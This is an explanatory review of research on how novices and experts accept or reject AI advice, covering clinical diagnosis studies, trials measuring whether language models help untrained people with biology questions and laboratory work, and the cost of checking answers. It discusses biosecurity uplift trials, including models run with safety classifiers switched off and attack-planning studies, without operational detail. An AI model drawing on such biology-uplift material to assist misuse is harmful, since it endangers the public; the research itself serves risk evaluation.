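Novices are said to accept nearly every AI answer, which suits a user who knows much less than the model. Summarising earlier research, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) write in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that novices tend to follow even poor advice, while experts discount advice that is better than their own judgement.

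The claim that novices over-rely on AI can mean that they accept more advice of any kind, that they accept more wrong advice, or that they end up less accurate because of it. One of these can be true without the others. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a novice and an expert each use it:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the model | 50 | 80 |
| Both right | 46 | 74 |
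| Only the model right | 44, of which the novice adopts 33 | 16, of which the expert adopts 4 |
| Only the person right | 4, of which the novice keeps 1 | 6, of which the expert keeps 5 |
| Right with the model | 80 | 83 |

The novice is far more easily misled, giving up three of four right answers when the model is wrong, while the expert gives up one of six. The novice still gains 30 points from using the model and the expert only 3, because the novice has many mistakes to correct and few right answers to lose. The expert finishes slightly ahead, and both score lower than the model alone.

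### Tutors and online workers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar pattern among real people. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first studied guidelines with examples, then judged some responses alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. The figures with AI are averages across the four ways the researchers presented the verdict.

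| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong, without and with its verdict | 51.6% and 69.6% | 53.6% and 79.6% |
| Errors where the AI was right, without and with its verdict | 25.1% and 18.1% | 22.3% and 10.8% |

Wrong AI verdicts added 26 points to the online workers' error rate and 18 points to the tutors'. But right verdicts helped the online workers more than the tutors, and the AI gave four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. If each group's error rates for right and wrong verdicts stayed the same, the online workers would outscore the tutors with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

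The online workers' larger improvement could be due to chance, although the groups clearly differed in how often they followed right and wrong verdicts. The tutors had more tutoring experience but were no better at this task when working alone, so their scepticism was based on little extra knowledge.

### Doctors and students on the same cases

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, six suggestions were accurate and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

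Radiologists scored about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the less expert physicians about 38 points lower. By that measure, the two groups were equally sensitive to the quality of the advice. But 42% of the less expert physicians misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Across all cases with wrong advice, the less expert physicians were wrong about 62% of the time and the radiologists about 50%. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of that difference probably arose because the less expert physicians found the cases harder.

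Two cases are too few to classify a physician as "susceptible", as Gaube and colleagues do with those who got both wrong. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to the actual 28% for each.

Unlike the Pakistani trial with planted errors, the experiment also compared advice that participants thought came from an AI with advice they thought came from a radiologist. This made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group. The less expert physicians' errors may therefore reflect deference to any stated diagnosis more than a particular trust in AI.

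*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) recorded doctors' answers before and after AI advice, so it shows more directly what the advice changed. The 22 doctors watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed early cancer or abnormal cells that precede it. The table is calculated from the published counts of 1,034 decisions.

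| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Correct with AI | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| AI alone | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Adoption rate | 38.3% (70 of 183) | 28.1% (16 of 57) |
| Resistance rate | 71.2% (37 of 52) | 72.2% (13 of 18) |
| Right answers abandoned although the AI agreed | 6 of 457 | 5 of 183 |

The non-experts adopted more of the correct advice and resisted wrong advice about as well as the experts, so they gained 7 points, while the experts gained 2.5. Few experts took part, so the difference in adoption rates could be due to chance.

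Roser and colleagues emphasise that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one despite correct advice, and that non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake. Both findings come from a single comparison of the 97 answers that doctors changed when the AI was right. Of the experts' 21 changes, 16 were improvements, compared with 70 of the non-experts' 76. Only five of the experts' changes were harmful, and a doctor who abandons a right answer that the AI supports may simply have reconsidered after watching the video again. The experts lost much more by keeping 41 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

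In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), students benefited less from AI advice than professionals did. The study had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each assess three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, with help from an AI that was right on 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time after seeing the AI's verdict, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, students gained 13.0 points and radiographers 14.7. Students were therefore more willing to change their answers but worse at judging when they should.

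The evidence for this is weak. The students' accuracy after wrong verdicts rests on 53 decisions and the radiographers' on 39. The published averages also give each examination equal weight, however many people assessed it. If every decision counts equally, accuracy falls by 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, which more than halves the gap between the groups.

Students and radiographers reported similar levels of trust, although they behaved differently. On a scale from 0 to 5, students' trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 during the study and radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. The radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this belief made their diagnoses no less accurate when the advice was right and no more accurate when it was wrong. In both studies, a survey of attitudes would have been a poor guide to behaviour.

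The smallest study found the largest difference between novices and experts. In Leroy, Lee and colleagues' *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), 21 clinicians read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. In half of the cases, software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right 68.75% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56.25%.

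But the trainees' 0% comes from four decisions and the trained clinicians' 66.7% from six, all about two children. One child's record mistakenly still contained a sentence saying the child had autism, while the software suggested otherwise. Across all cases, trainees scored 10 points lower with the software than without it and trained clinicians 9 points lower, and both drops could be due to chance. The trainees may have been more gullible, but there is no sign that they lost more accuracy overall.

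### Whether experience predicts who gains

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues included enough radiologists for a better test. Among 140 of them, AI clearly helped some and harmed others. Of the 136 who answered a survey, those with more than six years' experience gained about as much from AI as those with less. Specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before were equally poor predictors of who gained, and combining all three factors did not improve the prediction.

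A radiologist's accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they improved with it, once the analysis allowed for *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A radiologist who misreads several scans through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. Measuring starting accuracy and improvement on the same scans therefore makes weak readers appear to gain most, even if the AI does nothing. In this experiment, low starting accuracy was strongly related to improvement when both were measured on the same scans, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero when they were measured on different patients.

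A modest relationship may still exist, since Martin found in a larger sample from the same experiment that less accurate radiologists gained more. The AI's accuracy on the case in question mattered more clearly. The radiologists who were best without AI generally remained the best with it.

How much people change their decisions is a poor measure of how much they gain from AI. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency doctors in Turkey chest X-rays with AI markings that were always correct. Recent graduates changed their decisions about ordering a further scan the most. But among patients whose collapsed lung was hard to see, the share that doctors either recognised at first or sent for a scan rose by about 30 percentage points for general practitioners, emergency medicine trainees and specialists alike.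 Because no markings were wrong, the study can't show whether the graduates' readiness to change would have made their decisions worse when the AI made mistakes.

### Cautious dermatologists and trusting nurses

Two studies seem to show that specialists ignore AI and less specialised staff believe it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to rate 24 skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists gave a rating, saw one from an AI they knew was about 80% accurate, and could then revise their own. Their adoption rate was 10.0% and their resistance rate 85.6%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

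More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but this hardly affected their results. Those with up to five years' experience improved by 0.7 points and those with more by 1.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant saw 21 short patient descriptions with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

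The 50% can't be set against the dermatologists' resistance rate, because it includes mistakes that the nurses and physicians would have made without the AI. The published counts allow a closer comparison:

| | Dermatologists | Nurses and physicians |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 79% | 48% |
| Ended with a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 56% | 50% |
| Ended with a wrong answer when the AI was right | 30% | 16% |

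By this measure, the dermatologists did no better than the nurses when the AI was wrong, but the two groups had different tasks. A nurse could reject a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one, while a dermatologist had to give a correct rating. Dermatologists also got no credit for ratings near the middle of the scale, so one who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after correct advice counted as having rejected it. Their adoption rate would be higher if partial changes counted.

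Having to commit to an answer first may also have made the dermatologists less willing to change it, as it seems to have done with the veterinary radiologists. The contrast between the studies is therefore weak evidence about the effect of expertise. But each study does show a separate problem. The dermatologists did not use most of the help a good AI offered, and the nurses and physicians accepted many recommendations even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

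### Why expertise changes reliance

Experts can use their knowledge of a subject to notice wrong answers. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated wrong advice much lower than right advice, while the gap in less expert physicians' ratings was less than half as large. The pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* gave 50 general practitioners a fictitious AI's opinion of skin lesions. Right opinions raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% correctly disagreed when the AI was wrong. Those who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting its mistakes, and this knowledge was more useful than general experience.

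Confidence in their own view makes people less willing to accept advice, whether or not that confidence is justified. Wolczynski and colleagues say experts defer less mainly because they believe they are competent. They cite research in which professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. In their own experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on, perhaps because they grew tired of comparing it with their own opinions. When the AI advised on only some decisions, these participants accepted more of its advice, while those who thought they knew little tended to accept less.

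Knowledge and confidence usually grow together, but knowledge helps people tell right advice from wrong, while confidence mainly makes them more likely to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the nurse study, participants with more than ten years' experience and those with more self-confidence showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 68 people.

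Professional identity could add to experts' reluctance if accepting a machine's correction feels like failing at their job, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the doctors surveyed after the Barrett's study, 87.5% recommended AI for inexperienced examiners, but only 56.3% recommended it for Barrett's experts. They may have been protecting the experts' standing, or they may have thought experts didn't need help. When doctors were interviewed about why they had disregarded the AI, they could often say only that it "did not feel right". Among the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study, those who identified more strongly with their profession were more accurate, so professional identity can't be purely an obstacle.

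Experts also know what to ask. None of these experiments fully tests that advantage, because participants received the advice without having to describe the case to a chatbot. There is a hint of it in the autism study, where clinicians wrote down what they would tell a mental health specialist. Those who had finished training used about half as many words as the trainees and were three times as likely to refer to diagnostic criteria. Someone who can pick out the relevant facts for a colleague can probably do the same for a chatbot, which would reduce elicitation loss.

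### From trainees to people with no training

Most "novices" in these studies know a great deal. The non-experts in the study of Barrett's oesophagus averaged ten years in clinical practice, the less expert readers of chest X-rays were physicians, and even the student radiographers had begun to study the subject. In the mammogram study, planted categories misled inexperienced readers most often, but those readers were also radiologists.

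In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin diseases with help from an AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, reports that when the AI was right, explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13%, more than any other kind of explanation. The same explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes most of the laypeople's improvement to deference, and reports that vague or generic explanations convinced them more.

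Wrong advice affected the physicians much less. Columbia DBMI says the influence of the explanations fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear. This fits poorly with the result for general practitioners, only 10% of whom rejected a fictitious AI's mistakes, also on skin conditions. Medical training evidently offers some protection, but how much depends on the errors and on how the experiment presents them.

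The difficulty of recognising wrong answers is the finding that applies best to people with no training. If some physicians miss a mistaken diagnosis because they know too little dermatology, a person who knows none has even less to check it against. The possibility of a large gain also applies to untrained people, because they would get few answers right on their own and so have few to lose by following the AI.

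How much untrained people would gain is much less certain. These experiments usually asked people to choose between a few answers and automatically showed them the AI's opinion. In an open conversation, people also have to get the answer from the AI and pick it from several suggestions, which the Oxford participants did poorly. Longer tasks, such as those in the trials with biology novices, require many such choices.

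People without training won't necessarily accept whatever a model tells them. The people who hesitated over the fictional AI Theta's right answers had no special expertise. Trainees often know how much they have left to learn, which gives them a reason to defer. Someone who has read a little about a subject may not know this, and may reject right answers as confidently as an expert while being no better at catching wrong ones.

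## Trials of novices using AI on biology tasks

Two trials from 2026 gave language models to people with little or no training in biology. In one, novices worked on written questions and programming tasks. They scored far higher with models than without them, but often lower than the models alone. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and those with models were no more likely than those without to complete the main sequence of tasks. Neither trial measured how often people rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones, but both collected some evidence about trust.

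### Eight sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited 57 novices. Ten, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. The questions and tasks came from eight question sets. Novices could spend up to 90 minutes on a typical multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours on the longest task.

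Novices in the AI condition could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices in the control condition could search the internet but not use AI.

The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, an increase of about three and a half times. Their odds of answering correctly, meaning the number of right answers per wrong answer, were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

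Accuracy was low partly because the scoring was strict. In three of the sets, each question listed 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the true statements and none of the false ones.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
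| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert-level questions | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

On the pathogen questions, the novices tied with the average model, and the best one presumably scored higher. Their win on Humanity's Last Exam is also less impressive than it looks, because their 27.8% matches 5 right answers out of 18, and 4 would have given them 22.2%, almost the same as the best model. The researchers also stopped collecting data for this exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online.

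Comparing novices with the best model is a demanding test, because the researchers could identify that model only after scoring all the models. A novice who copied every answer from a weaker model would score below the best one, even without doubting any of the answers. The accuracy of the answers each novice received would be a fairer benchmark.

### Where the right answers went

Judging by the scores, the novices missed at least 49% of the best model's right answers on the molecular biology set and at least 30% on LAB-Bench. These are minimums because they count every right answer the novices gave as one that the model also gave. They assume that the novices and the model faced equally hard questions.

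These novices could paste in the whole question, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. Missing facts should therefore have harmed the novices' performance less than that of the Oxford participants. Most novices asked a model for a direct answer at some point, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often they then changed that answer.

Over-reliance can also explain part of the shortfall, because the novices could use several models. Like the trivia teams, they could believe one model's wrong answer when another model had the right one.

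The strict scoring also meant that small doubts could spoil many right answers. Suppose a model marks all eight statements in a question correctly, and a sceptical novice has a 5% chance of wrongly changing each mark. The novice will then spoil about a third of these fully correct answers. Correcting a wrong answer is harder than spoiling a right one, because the novice has to find every mistake without adding a new one.

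### Checking, doubt and confidence

Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the notes that participants wrote about their work. It classified 83.1% of participants with AI as having tried to verify a model's output, and 51.9% as having expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages match fractions of 77, which is more than the study's 57 participants, so they probably count some people once for each question set. A single mention was also enough to be counted, so a novice who checked one answer and copied the next ten would count as having tried to verify.

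Checking doesn't guarantee a better answer. One participant noticed that Claude accepted an option that Gemini rejected, and looked for outside information to settle it. Another felt reassured because different models mostly gave similar answers, but agreement is a good reason for confidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

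Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, although Zhang and colleagues don't give a figure. They suspect that under-reliance explains part of the shortfall. This is plausible because people who get about 5% of questions right on their own have few right answers to lose by deferring. But novices may also have deferred more on easier questions, where the models gave matching answers and clear explanations. They could then have scored higher because the models were more often right on those questions.

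Novices' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%. Equally confident novices without models averaged about 35%, so access to AI brought confidence somewhat closer to accuracy. Access also made near-total confidence more common. Some of these confident novices may have judged most of the statements in a question correctly and still scored nothing on it.

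Overconfidence of this kind could lead people either to accept a model's wrong answers or to reject its correct ones. But participants had usually discussed their answers with a model before rating their confidence, so the ratings don't show how confident they were in their own view when they overruled the model.

The novices also gave their best guess every half hour. On most question sets, those with models improved as they worked, while those without hardly did. Longer conversations seem to have helped overall, even if some of the questioning led people away from right answers.

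### Weaknesses of the question trial

Ten people produced the results for six of the eight question sets, including every row of the table. Each alternated between working with and without AI, which helps control for differences in ability. But the order was fixed rather than random, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Most were staff on hourly pay with no reward for right answers, so they may have checked the models' answers less carefully than someone with more at stake.

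On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without them scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups received the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with. Novices with models outscored the average model on this task, but two of the four models refused most or all of the requests and received zeros for them, so the average doesn't measure ability alone.

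Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices usually had up to 90. The comparison shows how useful the models were, but not that the novices had become better than experts at judging an answer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested both how well novices answered questions about laboratory work and how well they did the work itself. Their research nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

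The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The five tasks used low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and had their safety classifiers switched off, so blocked sensitive questions should not have been much of an obstacle.

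| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

In the first row, four people finished in one group and five in the other. The ratio of the success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

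After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a novice with AI models would be 1.42 times as likely as one without to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They estimated an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Novices with models also got further on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a higher share of novices with models than without reached the step. A modest benefit is therefore likely, though the trial can't establish it.

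Most forecasters had expected novices to do better. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Hong and colleagues quote forecasts of 27% success on the core sequence with models and 12% without. The forecasters overestimated what novices could do with the internet alone, and overestimated the benefit of AI even more.

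### Wrong advice and quick decisions

The best evidence about trust comes from the molecular cloning task. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Participants who used models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those who didn't, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

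Over-reliance would produce this pattern. A novice receives a plausible list within seconds, doesn't know enough to find fault with it, and hands it in. The mistake may not show up in the laboratory for days.

But the same result could have other causes. Some novices may have left out facts that the model needed, in which case its wrong advice was partly an elicitation loss. Others may have received a correct list and changed it. The study did not record what participants would have chosen before seeing a model's suggestion, so nobody can calculate an adoption or resistance rate.

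Novices may also have been sensible to follow the advice. The internet-only group was no better at choosing materials, so a novice who rejected a model's list would probably have chosen no more accurately without it. If so, "over-reliance" would describe what happened without identifying a mistake the novice could have avoided.

The trial also had no model-alone score, because a language model can't handle laboratory equipment, so it can't show whether novices using a model did worse than the model would alone. Wrong advice can explain why the models helped novices so little, but not why novices would do worse than the models.

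A later analysis suggests that the models' errors held participants back more than the trial's first reports implied. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes work by SecureBio and RAND on the participants' conversations. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

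Some of the gap between the models' strong benchmark scores and the novices' weak results therefore had nothing to do with users, because the models were worse at this work than their scores on biology questions suggested. If newer models give better advice, novices who follow it as readily as before should make fewer mistakes. Scepticism would then harm their results more, as it did for the student with the stronger chatbot in the earlier example.

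### How much practical skill mattered

Many laboratory tasks depend on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some skills better than text.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological misuse, arguing that the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support. Cell culture depends on careful handling and practised observation, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet, far more than the researchers had expected. Fewer than one in five managed molecular cloning, which depends more on choosing the right materials and designs.

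If so, bad advice may have done the most harm on the task that the most people failed to complete. This is only part of the explanation, because the internet-only group did just as badly without any advice from the models. Cloning also requires practical work after the materials arrive. Novices with models were ahead of the internet-only group at every step of cloning except the last.

People who used the models more were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either moderate harm or a large benefit from heavier use (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide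 a benefit.

Some novices probably didn't use the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner doesn't know how to describe. However, the number of images people uploaded did not predict success at cell culture. METR, an AI evaluation organisation where one of the trial's senior authors works, points out that the trial measured the combination of a model's capability and people's ability to use it. The trial may therefore underestimate what more practised users could do.

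Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. The first group had seen the models make mistakes, so its loss of faith may have been justified, but it may also have led some people to dismiss good advice later. The survey measured attitudes, and nobody has reported whether the novices became better at choosing which suggestions to follow.

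### Smaller trials and plans on paper

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had only ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The paper gives the internet group's final total as three, but describes only one further success, which would make two. Staff helped participants who were stuck, so the totals don't measure what novices could do by themselves.

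The pilot's most useful finding for the study of trust came during preparations, when the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A novice can notice this mistake without training in biology but still not know what to press, just as people who rejected a wrong suggestion in earlier experiments often had no right answer to use instead. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that confident mistakes like this can waste hours and encourage unsafe improvisation, though the pilot did not measure either effect.

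Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but users then complained that its answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the experiment down. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that long answers may win people's trust, but someone at a laboratory bench also has to find the instruction they need.

Other trials have asked people to plan a biological attack without doing laboratory work. They show little about trust, because the researchers scored the finished plans and not the decisions behind them. In a 2024 RAND study, plans written with language models were not detectably better than plans written with the internet alone. Some participants had trouble with models that refused to answer, so they may have had less advice to misjudge.

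In OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4, biologists with doctorates gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference is real, the biologists may have asked better questions or caught more of the model's mistakes. In a trial that Anthropic described in 2025, even the best plan from people using its model contained errors that would have made it fail. It is impossible to tell from the plan alone whether the user introduced those errors or accepted them from the model.

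A small study by Kevin Esvelt (2025) comes closer to showing over-reliance. Trained biologists tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard, and those with language models did slightly worse than those without. Information invented by the models misled some of the people using them. The difference in scores could be due to chance, but the study suggests that general training in biology doesn't always help people recognise false claims about a new subject.

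*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the two main trials and concludes that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. This is plausible, but the headline figures exaggerate the difference. The question trial's 4.16 is an odds ratio, while the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. The question trial's ratio of success rates would be about 3.5. The models may also have been more accurate on the written questions than on the choices novices faced in the laboratory, which would produce a difference even if people trusted them equally in both.

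### Later models

Both main trials used models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory comparison with models from 2026. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and recommends a new trial about every six months.

In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes one of the newer trials of planning. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, and none of their plans was fully workable. Since the participants were experts, the result is a poor guide to how novices would judge the same answers.

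Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small November trial with novices. Participants wrote a plan with either Beam or a competitor, Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Those with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was meant to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models people could already use. It involved no laboratory work and did not separate bad advice from advice that people misjudged. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

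### How to isolate errors of trust

A trial could separate these causes by recording individual decisions as well as final results. In a harmless laboratory task, a novice might have to choose materials and a method, then decide whether an early result looks normal. If novices recorded each choice before and after seeing the model's answer, researchers could calculate adoption and resistance rates.

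The mistakes should be the model's own rather than planted, so that the results reflect ordinary use. Some participants should also see the answer without committing to a choice first, to show how much committing affects the result.

Three comparisons would then separate the main sources of loss:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of a set of prepared model answers, and of the final choices of novices who saw them | Errors of trust |
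| The accuracy of the prepared answers, and of the answers that other novices got in open conversation | Elicitation loss |
| The results when a trained technician carries out a novice's choices, and when the novice does | Lack of practical skill |

The first difference combines the right answers that novices reject with the wrong ones they correct, so researchers would need to report the two separately. The technician could also carry out a plan written entirely by the model, which would give laboratory work something close to a model-alone score. Hong and colleagues did not have one.

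Recording decisions would also provide more information from each participant. The laboratory trial had 153 participants but only nine completions of the core sequence. If each participant had made 20 recorded choices, the researchers would have had 3,060 decisions to analyse. Choices by the same person tend to resemble one another, so these would provide less information than 3,060 independent observations, but still far more than nine completions.

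Researchers could recover some of this information from finished trials. Experts could read the conversations, mark each piece of advice as right or wrong without knowing how the participant did, and check whether the participant followed it. METR lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of text as one of the unsolved difficulties of such trials. Even a complete search would not show which right answers participants had given up, because it would not reveal what they believed before they asked.

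The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. METR says that most of this cost is fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. The decisions about materials and methods don't require a laboratory, so researchers could test those first, with many more novices, and keep the laboratory sessions for measuring practical skill.

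## What it costs to check an AI answer in different kinds of misuse

A user who can't judge an answer may still be able to test it. Someone who knows nothing about locks can't tell by looking whether a key will open a door, but can find out by turning it. A test like this protects users from both trusting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing they found the answer.

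How much people lose through misplaced trust therefore depends partly on *verification cost*, which is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether an answer is right, plus the risk that checking will injure the person or draw attention to them. This cost differs greatly between kinds of misuse.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if:

cost of the check < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided

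Suppose a chatbot recommends a primer to someone about to paint the outside of a house. There is a 10% chance that the primer is unsuitable, a £5 test patch would reveal an unsuitable primer 80% of the time, and repainting the house would cost £2,000. The patch is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £160, far more than its price. If the chatbot recommended an unsuitable primer only once in a thousand times, the patch would be worth £1.60, and the homeowner should skip it.

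A check can also be worthless even when the advice is quite likely to be wrong. A test patch that dries overnight can't show that the paint will peel in five years. And if the homeowner has no better primer to switch to, finding the problem saves only the cost of going ahead.

The rule doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose the patch also fails for 10% of suitable primers, perhaps because the wall was damp that day. Out of 100 recommendations, it would fail for 8 of the 10 bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. A homeowner who rejected the advice whenever the patch failed would therefore reject more good recommendations than bad ones, so a noisy check can replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

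### Ten steps with a 10% chance of error

Checks matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of going wrong. If the person can test each step and redo it until it works, a step takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, attempts, and the whole task takes about 11 attempts.

If the person sees only the end result, all ten steps have to go right in the same run. That happens 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, so the person needs an average of 2.9 runs, or about 29 step-attempts. The difference grows quickly with the length of the task:

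| Steps in the task | Chance that one run succeeds | Step-attempts if the person can test each step | Step-attempts if only the end result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 35% | 11 | 29 |
| 20 | 12% | 22 | 165 |

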